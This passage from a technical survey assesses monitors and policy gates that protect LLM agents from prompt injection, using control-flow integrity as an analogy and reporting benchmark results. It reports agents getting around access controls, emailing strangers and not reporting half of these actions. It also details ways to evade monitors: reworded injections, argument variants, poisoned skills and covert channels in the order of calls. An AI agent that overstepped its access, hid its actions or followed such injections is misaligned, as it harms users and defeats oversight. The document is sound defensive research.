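The larger tests comprised 720 AgentDojo episodes and the 400 coding-agent runs mentioned earlier. In neither did Santos-Grueiro observe an "escape", meaning a call that ran with an unauthorised field, effect or invocation. The coding-agent episodes ended as follows:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 231 |
| The software could not parse the model's output | 73 |
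| No authorisation for the proposed effect | 61 |
| The call ran, but the task failed | 35 |

The agent therefore failed in 42% of the episodes. The escape count does not measure task completion, and a gate that refused every call would also have zero escapes.

The 720 AgentDojo episodes cover six test conditions, only some of which used the full check on effects. Across all six conditions, there were 199 safe completions. The full check admitted 204 calls, and the result of no escapes is based on those calls, not on all 720 episodes.

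The definition of an escape also assumes that the policy is right. If a validator approves a harmful patch, the call has authority and does not count as an escape. The count also excludes any tool that the agent can reach without going through the gate. The result is good evidence that the gate enforces its policy, but little evidence of whether someone else's policy would be adequate.

In a separate test, four open-weight models wrote 240 complete actions. Of these, 45 contained an unauthorised field and 16 were calls the model had no authority to make. The gate stopped all of these unsafe actions from running.

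For open-weight models, the software that runs the model can also hide untrusted text while the model generates a protected field. Companies that use a hosted model cannot inspect its internals, so they can only control what text they send it for each field. In a test on 800 stored proposals from hosted models, all 85 unsafe choices were blocked.

Someone still has to write the policy. Santos-Grueiro's policy covers 24 tools and other points where an action takes effect. These have 149 fields in total, 85 of which needed protection. A review of the first version found 18 problems, nine of them serious. They included payloads that nobody had marked as able to change what a tool does, and approvals that the policy allowed to be given in ordinary language.

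## Where the assumptions of control-flow integrity fail for agents

Abadi and colleagues could state a precise guarantee for CFI because compiled programs meet five conditions: the control-flow graph exists before the program runs, nobody can rewrite the code, each instruction has a small and known effect, the checks cover every transfer of control, and a correct run never leaves the graph. Agents can break each of these conditions, sometimes with no attacker present.

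### The graph exists before execution

A compiled program contains every path it can take, so an analysis can find them before any input arrives. An agent's correct path depends on the request and often on what the agent reads while carrying it out. When Bob asks his agent to do the tasks on his to-do list, only the call that fetches the list is predictable. Tiffany and colleagues point out that a control-flow graph drawn in advance must permit every tool after that call, or it would rule out some legitimate list.

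A narrower guess at the permitted tools can make the task fail. In one AgentDojo task, the to-do list was in an email. A model chose the permitted tools from the request alone and left out `send_email` because the user had not asked for any email to be sent. The list turned out to require a reply. Sapien's run-time holes handled this case, but only by letting the list's contents influence the policy.

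Adding branches to a plan helps with a few foreseeable problems, but *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that nobody can list every error in advance for a task such as debugging. A plan can also lack an ordinary step. In *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who asks an agent to book the Airbnb that Bob recommended by email. If Bob's email only links to a shared document with the details, a plan written from the request has no step that opens the document.

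Systems that label untrusted data run into a problem when the agent plans again after each result. In an ordinary program, an untrusted branch condition taints whatever the program decides inside that branch, and the branch eventually ends. *Trident* observes that an agent that keeps replanning never reaches such an end, so the labels only rise, until they are too restrictive to be useful.

#### Planned and policy-bound agents on AgentDyn

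AgentDojo hardly tests any of this. Li and colleagues count only 6 of its 97 tasks as requiring planning during the run, while *Trident* counts 20 that depend on what the agent reads. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to fill this gap. Its 60 tasks cover shopping, GitHub and daily life. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and give the agent 33 tools instead of 20. Combined with 28 attacker goals, they make 560 attack cases.

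Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, followed by the attack success rate:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 60.0% / 11.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% / 4.2% | 1.7% / 0.0% | 1.7% / 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 13.3% / 0.0% |
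| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 3.1% |

The tool filter chose the permitted tools at the start and removed some that the agent turned out to need. CaMeL could not depart from its program. With so many tools, Progent assigned permissions badly, and its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT did best of the four but still relied too much on its first plan.

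These figures probably make the restricted agents look somewhat worse than they would be in practice. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the results do not cover deployments in which a person approves changes to the plan. *AutoDojo* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, leaves CaMeL out because it would need extensive policies for each suite. *AutoDojo* also classes 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified and 12 as leaving the choice of action open. A fixed plan should be able to complete a few of the fully specified tasks, so CaMeL's score of zero may partly reflect how it was set up.

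Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55.0% of the tasks with no restriction on its calls, and 9.0% of attacks succeeded. The attacks all used one standard template, and this kind of model did poorly against Peng and colleagues' trained attacker, so its apparent advantage over every row in the table in the trade-off between task completion and security may not hold against other attacks.

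Trident's fill-in rules are the most careful published attempt to let untrusted content influence the path within limits. Under attack, however, Trident still failed most runs in which the content determines which actions to take.

### Code cannot be rewritten

CFI relies on the processor to keep a program's code read-only. If an attacker could overwrite a function, a legal call to it would run the attacker's instructions.

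An agent's tools often come from other people, who can change them. Peters-Gill and colleagues treat tool descriptions as trusted, so anyone who can edit one can influence the plan. Someone who can edit a tool's code doesn't need to change the plan, because they can change what a permitted call does.

This has already happened with OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and loads "skills" contributed by its community. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that planted hundreds of malicious skills in the public registry. Some posed as trading or productivity tools and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. An audit of 42,447 skills found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

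Qu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, which must preserve the meaning of a program as it translates it into machine code. An agent translates a request into actions, and they propose four properties that must all hold if the actions are to match the request:

| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from the user | The agent forwards all mail because an email told it to |
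| Data flow integrity | Data reaches only destinations authorised to receive it | A bug report to a colleague includes passwords from a settings file |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant persuasion does not change the agent's decisions | A paper's boasts about its own fame earn it a better review |
| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | An image generator also copies the user's login keys |

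They argue that these are enough because, at each step, an agent can reason about data, construct a tool call or run a tool. Judgment integrity protects the reasoning, instruction and data flow integrity protect the construction of the call, and tool integrity protects its execution. CFI mainly concerns the first row of the table.

Qu and colleagues then rated eleven defences. None of the six designed for agents in general, which include CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT, covers tool integrity, because all six assume that tools behave as declared. The five designed for OpenClaw cover it partially, and no defence fully covers all four properties. Qu and colleagues rated the defences by reading their designs, not by attacking them, and the ratings may be generous. For example, they rated CaMeL as fully covering data flow, despite the gaps that Garby and colleagues found in its tracking.

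The available defences protect the plan better than the tools. ACE hides tool descriptions from its first planner. An operator can also freeze each tool's code and description at a reviewed version, which restores the read-only condition but does not help if the reviewed version was already malicious. Scanning the code can miss behaviour an attacker disguised. A sandbox can keep an image generator away from the user's keys, but it cannot stop a mail tool from misusing the mailbox it needs. Qu and colleagues suggest running tools in an instrumented environment and comparing what they do with what they declare, though a tool could behave well during the test.

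### Each node has a small, known effect

The gadget `movl %eax, 24(%edx); ret` writes one value to one address and returns, and the processor's manual defines this behavior exactly. Some tools are nearly as well defined. The arguments of a `send_money` call include the recipient and the amount, so a monitor can determine what the call will do.

Suppose the office assistant could handle the Acme request with a single call to `run_python`, a tool that runs Python code. The permitted graph would have one node, and a script that forwards the invoice would take the same path through it as a script that uploads the whole mailbox. To tell the two apart, the monitor would have to analyse the script. No algorithm can do this correctly for every script, so a monitor that blocks every harmful script would also have to reject some harmless ones. Tiffany and colleagues think that checks on arguments cannot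 do this analysis.

Disabling the Python tool, as they did in their tests, works where narrow tools are enough for the task, but a coding agent that cannot run code is of little use.

For a coding agent, the more promising response is to move the check below the tool call, to the system calls that Forrest and colleagues monitored in the 1990s. A script can contain any code, but it still has to request each file or network connection from the operating system, and each request has a limited effect. CompGuard, the defence from the coding-agent study, enforces its limits at this level and did much better than filtering the text of tool calls. However, the user's intention is harder to see at this level, because a connection to a mail server looks much the same whether the message is going to accounting or to an attacker.

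### The monitor sees every transfer

In a program protected by CFI, every computed jump, call and return is checked first, and control cannot move any other way. Every tool call an agent makes can also pass through a monitor, provided the agent cannot bypass the harness. But an attacker can influence the agent, or get information out of it, without causing a tool call that looks wrong.

**Changes between calls.** One tool can write a file that another later reads, and the monitor may not detect the connection. The file may also change after the agent checks it. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) gives the example of a report that passes a scan for sensitive data and then changes before the upload. The paper's system, ARGUS, ties the scan result to the file's contents and checks again immediately before the upload. A related problem is that permissions can expire or change after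 the agent plans an action. In scripted tests of this problem, ARGUS rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated permissions.

An agent can do harm through its final answer to the user alone. An injection can make it summarise an email wrongly or include a phishing link, and Sequeira and colleagues exclude such cases from their defence because there is no tool call to block. An attacker can also persuade the agent to stop working, which doesn't require a call either.

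Judgment integrity would cover a distorted answer. Write *q* for the request, *d* for the data the agent must read, and *δ* for an addition to the data that has no bearing on the right answer. The agent's decision *J* should then satisfy

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

for every such *δ*. Nobody knows how to guarantee this. Planner isolation does not help here, because a model that reviews a paper has to read the paper.

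**The order and timing of permitted calls.** A policy that lets an agent do several jobs in any order also lets a hijacked agent encode a message in the order it chooses. Five two-step jobs can be carried out in 113,400 different orders, so someone who observes all ten steps could learn up to log₂ 113,400 ≈ 16.8 bits, more than enough for a four-digit code. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien does not prevent leaks of this kind. Forcing a single order would close this channel, but the agent could still leak information through the timing of its calls, and the policy would lose the flexibility it was meant to allow.

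**Memory between sessions.** Qu and colleagues describe an agent that reads one user's private budget, stores it in memory and repeats it to a different user in a later session. They want data labels to persist across sessions, but a monitor that resets with each request cannot keep them.

Narisetty and colleagues compared seven defences that work outside the model and found that most controlled actions well but were weak at protecting confidentiality and at preventing leaks through control decisions. CaMeL's developers demonstrated such leaks in their system.

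### A departure from the graph means an attack

A correct program never leaves a conservative control-flow graph, so one that does is under attack or has a serious bug and should be stopped. But an agent may leave its graph because a website is down or because nobody foresaw a legitimate step. Unrecorded workflows accounted for half of AgentGuardian's false rejections.

An agent can also do something dangerous when it is only trying to work around an error. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave agents simple tasks and simulated ordinary errors, such as missing files, pages that would not load and refused permissions. No attacker was involved. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), the agent did something rated as a medium or high risk, such as searching unrelated files, getting around access controls or emailing strangers. The agents did not report half of these behaviours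 to the user. The exact percentage depends on the set-up, because a language model did the rating, using categories that the researchers had reviewed, and several of the agents had full access to files and a shell.

In a trial run, an agent could not find a text file on a researcher's website. It wrote a script to guess other addresses, found the researcher's GitHub account and read every text file there. One file contained a well-known safety benchmark that included requests for help making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems blocked the account, and the incident eventually reached campus security. A strict control-flow graph could have stopped the agent after the first error, but an alarm that treated the departure from it as an injection would have been wrong.

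An attacker can exploit this persistence without writing anything the agent reads. Ma and colleagues studied tasks with a required safeguard, such as scanning a report before uploading it. An attacker who shares the scanning service's quota can use it up, and the agent may then upload the report unscanned.

The researchers tested seven models on twelve kinds of task. When they made the safeguard fail, the agent continued without the required protection in 41 of 249 runs that ended normally. When they put faults in random places, it did so in 9 of 247. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 cases, which would therefore have passed a test that checked only the result.

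Enforcing a fixed sequence of calls would block the unscanned upload, but it would also block an agent that switched to a different scanner, even though the user would want that switch. Checking only which tools were called is not enough either, because their order can matter. If a task requires a backup, an agent that edits the file before copying it uses the same tools as one that copies it first, but it saves the wrong version.

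#### Checking conditions instead of the route

ARGUS checks whether the conditions for an action hold, whatever steps the agent took to reach it. For an upload, the conditions might be a clean scan of the current file and permission to send it. If the scanner fails, the agent still has permission but still needs a clean scan. It can propose another route. ARGUS tries that route in isolation, then checks the conditions again just before the upload.

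Ma and colleagues compared this with an unprotected agent in 864 new runs. Protection was lost 97 times without enforcement and never in the 576 runs with it. Helping the agent recover, rather than only blocking it, raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek Flash completed safely during service failures by 22.2 percentage points, though the benefit varied between models. This seems to be the best published answer to honest detours, but someone has to write down the conditions for each action, and any condition they leave out is not enforced.

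*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a graph to guide the agent instead. It turns a company's customer-service policy into a workflow graph, and a second model tracks each request's position in it. Before the agent replies to the customer, this model gives the agent the next required step.

With GPT-5.4, the share of tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged over airline, retail and telecom service. Telecom, where the policy prescribes the order of many steps, had the largest gain, from 19% to 61%. A guard that checked only calls that change data reached 20% there, because much of the telecom procedure involves no such calls.

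This guidance is not CFI, because the system blocks only the first unauthorised change after each customer message and then lets the agent continue unchecked until the next message. A hijacked agent could get past it by repeating the blocked call.

### Giving the agent a fixed program again

All these difficulties arise because the agent makes up its program as it goes. Geambasu and colleagues propose that it mostly stop doing this. In their AI Workflow Store, a team of software-engineering agents designs, tests and attacks a workflow before anyone relies on it, and human experts can review the result. The user's own agent then picks a suitable workflow and fills in the details. Engineering a workflow this carefully costs too much for one request, but many users can share the cost by using the same workflow.

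For the Airbnb request, such a process might produce a button in the mail program that appears when an email recommends a place on a trusted booking site. Nothing happens until the user clicks the button, so an attacker who fools the model that reads the email can make the button appear where it shouldn't but can't trigger a payment alone.

A reviewed workflow restores several of CFI's conditions at once. Its graph exists before the request, its code has a fixed version, and its designers can use narrow tools. How much protection remains depends on what the agent does when nothing in the store fits:

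| Version | If no workflow fits | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One workflow per request | The agent waits for a new workflow or refuses | Immediate help with anything new |
| Chained workflows | The agent waits for a new workflow, then adds it to the chain | Assurance that anyone has tested the combination |
| Workflows built in the background | The agent improvises, and the store has a workflow next time | Protection for the first request of each kind |

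The store would be a target. An attacker might get a workflow with a hidden flaw accepted, or make a fake one rank above the real one in agents' searches. Geambasu and colleagues offer a vision without measurements. Their two main hypotheses remain untested: that automated engineering can make workflows robust enough, and that people's requests overlap enough to share them.

*GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a similar system that is partly in use. Workflows are diagrams, and the agent may only retrieve, write, edit, fill in, launch or schedule them. Separate software carries out the steps, so the agent chooses the next call only where the diagram has a step for an AI decision.

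The design also includes a library of workflows with machine-checked proofs that each one meets its stated conditions. A diagram in this library must run in a single sequence with no loops, which rules out even "if the reviewer rejects the report, start again". Ordinary diagrams may contain loops but are checked only at run time. The proofs also rely on assumptions about what outside systems, people and AI models contribute, and the danger to an agent that reads hostile mail comes from those contributions.

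An early version, which did not yet have the proofs, ran for a year in three clinics and completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs. A run counted as complete once the software had created an order in the patient-record system, whatever happened afterwards. Morris and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to outside systems, such as missing permissions in one large organisation. The pilot shows that fixed workflows are practical for repetitive office work, but it did not test them against attacks.

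An agent limited to one workflow per request can handle Bob's to-do list only if someone has already built a workflow for that particular combination of tasks. If the agent can chain workflows, it can read the list and choose one for each item, but then the page's text determines which workflows run, so an attacker who can edit the page can choose them too. The attacker can run only whole workflows that others wrote, just as a return-into-libc attacker can call only whole library functions. Whether that is safe enough depends on what the most dangerous workflow in the store can do.

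## Testing an enforcement layer

A claim such as "attacks succeeded in 1% of cases" means little unless the reader knows who chose the attacks, which model the agent ran on and what the policy left open. Researchers test enforcement layers in three ways:

| Test | What the tester does | What a bad result shows | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | Runs a stock set of injections written without this defence in mind | Known attacks work | The agent and the defence together resist these attacks |
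| Adapted attacks | Lets an attacker redesign the injections to beat this defence | A working attack exists | This attacker, with this much effort, found none |
| Permission analysis | Assumes the attacker already controls the agent and looks for a harmful sequence the policy permits | The policy has a gap, though a real model might not fall for the attack | The policy blocks that goal whatever the model does, if the monitor works and the tester missed no route |

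Permission analysis is closest to the original CFI work, which assumed an attacker who could change anything in data memory. Tiffany and colleagues used permission analysis to test Sapien.

Tests with fixed attacks have made defences look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues recount how Nasr and others designed attacks for each of twelve published defences, most of which had published attack success rates near zero. Against most of the twelve, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. All twelve worked by prompting, training or filtering, and none restricted the agent's actions, so the result doesn't carry over directly to monitors. But most monitors, too, have been tested only against fixed attacks.

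### Separating the model from the monitor

When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their multi-agent benchmark on GPT-5.5 with no defence, none of the 949 attacks succeeded. A defence that did nothing would therefore also have had a 0% attack success rate on that model. They warn against treating the result as evidence of general robustness, because large-scale tests with adapted attacks have found some that work against every frontier model tested.

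A defence can also achieve an attack rate of zero by stopping the agent from working, as CaMeL did on AgentDyn. Tests should therefore also report the attack rate with the defence switched off and the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with it on.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, go further and count two events separately: the model proposes the attacker's call, and the call takes effect. They ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks with 12 tools. Each defence faced 156 fixed attacks per model:

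| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: took effect | 7B: proposed | 7B: took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Marked data, warning and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
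| Monitor limited to the task's needs | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |

With the strictest monitor, the models still proposed the attacker's call most of the time, so the low rate of completed attacks came from the monitor blocking those calls. The detector instead kept the model from proposing the call. It appears to do better than the monitor on the 7B model, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, none of them designed to evade the detector.

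The two kinds of argument check look equally good in this test, although one is much weaker. Aljumaily and colleagues also wrote 33 working variants of the attacks, using tricks such as several recipients in one field, a file path that climbs out of the permitted folder, or a web address that only resembles a permitted one. They then asked which variants each monitor would let through:

| Monitor | Variants admitted, of 33 |
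|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 27 |
| Simple argument checks | 18 |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 |
| Monitor limited to the task's needs | 1 |

The fixed attacks never varied their arguments, so they could not reveal the difference between the simple and hardened checks. In a simulation where the attacker could vary the arguments and had up to 25 attempts, 85% of attack campaigns beat the simple checks and 31% beat the hardened ones. The simulation relied on an assumption about how readily the model would obey, but the monitors in it were real code. Anyone who builds a monitor can run attack variants directly through it, which takes little time and needs no language model.

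### An independent adaptive test of Progent

Progent lets a language model revise its rules as the agent works. Its developers tested attacks on this step using GPT-4o and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated the test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the rules.

One test of Progent paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites with every attacker goal in the same suite. The agent faced AgentDojo's standard attack without Progent, the same attack with Progent, and a new attack written to beat Progent.

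The new attack targeted the same step. It described the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved, in the hope that the model revising the rules would permit it. The table shows averages over three runs:

| Suite | Attack success: no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack | Utility under attack: no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
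|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent reduced attack success to about a sixth, and the adapted attack did worse than the standard one overall, probably because the polite wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model was less persuasive to the agent. The low figure may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. In banking, the adapted attack did slightly better than the standard one, but only by one or two cases per run.

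No attack worked in Workspace even without Progent, so the zeros there can't be used to measure Progent's effect. Narisetty and colleagues checked that the set-up was not at fault. In one run, the agent read an injection in a calendar entry, ignored it and correctly answered the user's question. The agent could achieve three of the six attacker goals when asked directly, so inability explains only part of the result. Excluding Workspace, the three means would be about 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%.

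The defence also reduced utility by more than half on Slack and by almost half on Workspace, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Narisetty and colleagues are careful about the limits of their result:

- They tested one defence and one hand-written attack template.
- The agent was weak, and the rule-writing model was weaker than the one Progent's developers used.
- Eight tasks per suite is a narrow sample. They left out the Travel suite because the agent got stuck in very long loops.
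- They did not use an attack optimised with access to the model's weights.
- They did not try an attack that reaches its goal through calls the rules already permit.

The runs repeated the same tasks with the model's randomness turned down, so the small spread between them shows only that the measurement is repeatable. Other tasks might give different results.

### Broader adaptive tests

*AutoDojo* automates the attacker. A language model starts from known injections, sees how many user tasks each one hijacked, writes a new injection and tries again, for six rounds. It doesn't know which defence is running or what the user asked for. The test covers 389 cases from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites. Each cell below gives attack success with the fixed attack, then with the adapted one. PIGuard, included for comparison, is a filter that deletes sentences that look like injected instructions:

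| Model | No defence | PIGuard | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% / 52.4% | 0.0% / 28.0% | 8.2% / 7.7% | 2.6% / 6.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% / 8.7% | 0.0% / 5.1% | 1.8% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 1.0% | 1.8% / 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% / 34.7% | 0.0% / 4.6% | 1.5% / 3.6% | 3.9% / 9.0% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% / 16.5% | 0.0% / 10.5% | 2.8% / 4.6% | 1.3% / 2.8% | 0.8% / 0.5% |
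| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% / 1.8% | 0.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.3% / 1.5% | 0.3% / 0.5% |

The adapted rate is sometimes lower because the attacker had to submit a new injection even when an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever worked best, so the higher number in each cell is more relevant.

PIGuard appeared perfect against the fixed attack, but it let through an adapted attack in which the injected text was a plausible bill with an updated account number and no sentence that read like an instruction. The agent paid the attacker. Rewording the attack was much less effective against the defences that restrict calls. DRIFT, which depends on a language model's judgment during the run, was the most vulnerable of these, and its attack rate more than doubled on every model.

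Progent's averages obscure a weakness on requests that leave the choice of action to something the agent reads, such as a to-do list. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, successful attacks on these requests rose from 1 to 5 of 24 cases. A test should report such requests separately because they give an enforcement layer the least information to work with.

These rates are lower bounds for Progent and DRIFT. To save money, the attacker practised against versions that used a cheaper supporting model than the final test did.

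*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents built on diffusion language models. No adapted attack succeeded when the policy was fixed before the agent saw any injection. When a language model selected the policy, attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three suites.

Together, these tests are good evidence that restricting calls remains more effective than filtering text when the attacker adapts. They provide less evidence about an attacker who studies a policy and plans an attack using the calls it permits. AutoDojo's attacker never saw the policy, and Narisetty and colleagues left that kind of attack for later work.

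### Why counting removed calls says little

It is tempting to measure a permitted graph by how much it forbids. CFI researchers did this with a metric called average indirect target reduction (AIR). For a program with *n* indirect transfers, where transfer *j* may go to the set of addresses *Tⱼ* and the code has size *S*,

AIR = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (1 − |*Tⱼ*| / *S*)

*HCIC* (2018) reports that its hardware-assisted CFI scheme reduces indirect targets by more than 99.8%. But in a library of 1.2 million bytes, like the one Shacham searched, the remaining 0.2% would be 2,400 addresses, and Shacham needed only three gadgets to write a value into memory.

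*CFINSIGHT* (Frassetto, Jauernig and colleagues, 2022) notes that most papers using the metric report values above 99%, and that attackers have still beaten such systems. In its example, an attacker controls one function pointer and wants to reach a system call that can switch off memory protection. Three loose policies each allow one extra edge from that pointer. One policy's extra edge leads only to a well-written function that the attacker cannot exploit, while another's leads almost straight to the system call, yet all three policies get the same score. *CFINSIGHT* therefore measures the number and length of the paths to a system call.

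*Lockdown* (2014) correctly observes that stopping one exploit doesn't rule out others along permitted paths, and then uses a version of target reduction as its only measure of strength.

Burow, Carr and colleagues (2017), in *Control-Flow Integrity: Precision, Security, and Performance*, call AIR a weak proxy for security. They instead group the targets that a check does not distinguish, such as all the functions marked with the number 17 in the sorting example, and divide the number of groups by the size of the largest group. One large group therefore lowers the score even if the rest are small. They add that a better metric would consider whether a group contains dangerous functions and how easily an attacker can reach it. They consider having a person attack each program the gold standard, but this was too laborious for their comparison.

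#### An agent with 3 of 20 tools

Suppose the office assistant has 20 tools, and its graph for the Acme request permits three of them at every step: `search_mail`, `find_contact` and `forward_mail`. By analogy with AIR, the reduction is

1 − 3/20 = 85%

The reduction is larger over a whole run. The graph permits 3⁴ = 81 of the 20⁴ = 160,000 possible sequences of four calls, so it removes 99.95% of them.

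But the graph doesn't restrict the recipient of `forward_mail`. An attacker plants a message that tells the assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The assistant calls `search_mail` and then `forward_mail`, both of which the graph permits, and the attacker has the contract. Changing the graph shows how little the percentage has to do with the theft:

| Permitted at each step | Reduction | Can the attacker receive the contract? |
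|---|---|---|
| The three tools, any recipient | 85% | Yes |
| `search_mail` and `forward_mail`, any recipient | 90% | Yes |
| The three tools, but forwarding only to accounting | 85% | No |
| The same, plus 15 tools that only read the user's own files | 10% | No |

The last graph has by far the worst score but still prevents the theft. Permission analysis is more useful here because it starts with the harm, such as mail leaving the company, and covers both tools and their arguments.

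The harms also differ in size. Aljumaily and colleagues rate each action's severity from 0 to 10, with 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email and 10 for sending out confidential data. In their simulation of a fully hijacked agent, attacks got past the strictest monitor in 23% of episodes, but the average harm was 0.69 because most of the remaining attacks put false text in permitted reports and emails. The ratings are the researchers' own judgment and depend on the tool, not the content, so a false safety report counts as a minor harm. Operators would need to set their own ratings.

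### What to report

Anyone who publishes or buys an enforcement layer should expect at least these figures:

- **Attack success with and without the defence**, on the same model and the same attacks, together with how often the model proposed the attacker's call. The report should say whether the attacker could adapt and what the attacker knew.
- **Goals a hijacked agent could still reach** under the policy, listed by severity.
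- **The benign failure rate**, meaning the share of legitimate tasks that fail, compared with the same agent undefended. The comparison can go either way. In Aljumaily and colleagues' test, the strictest monitor raised the 1.5B model's completion rate from 50% to 71%, because it blocked unauthorised calls that the model made with no attacker present.
- **Recovery after a block**, meaning how often a refused call leads to a permitted one and a finished task. Tiffany and colleagues found large differences between benchmarks, so an average over several kinds of task can mislead.
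- **Delay per call and per task.** A figure for each check leaves out the time Sapien spends writing its policy, and also the extra planning after each refusal, which took 7 to 11 seconds on Toolathlon.
- **The number of cases and an interval, above all when the count is zero.** If no attack succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the upper end of the exact 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or roughly 3.7/*n* when *n* is large. Dang's 0 of 14 is consistent with a true rate of up to 23%, and 0 of 949 with up to about 0.4%. Related cases make the real uncertainty larger. The strictest monitor's 8% on the 7B model came from a single task, in which all 12 attacks succeeded. Treating the 156 attacks as independent gives an interval of 4% to 13%, while allowing for the choice of tasks widens it to between 0% and 23%.
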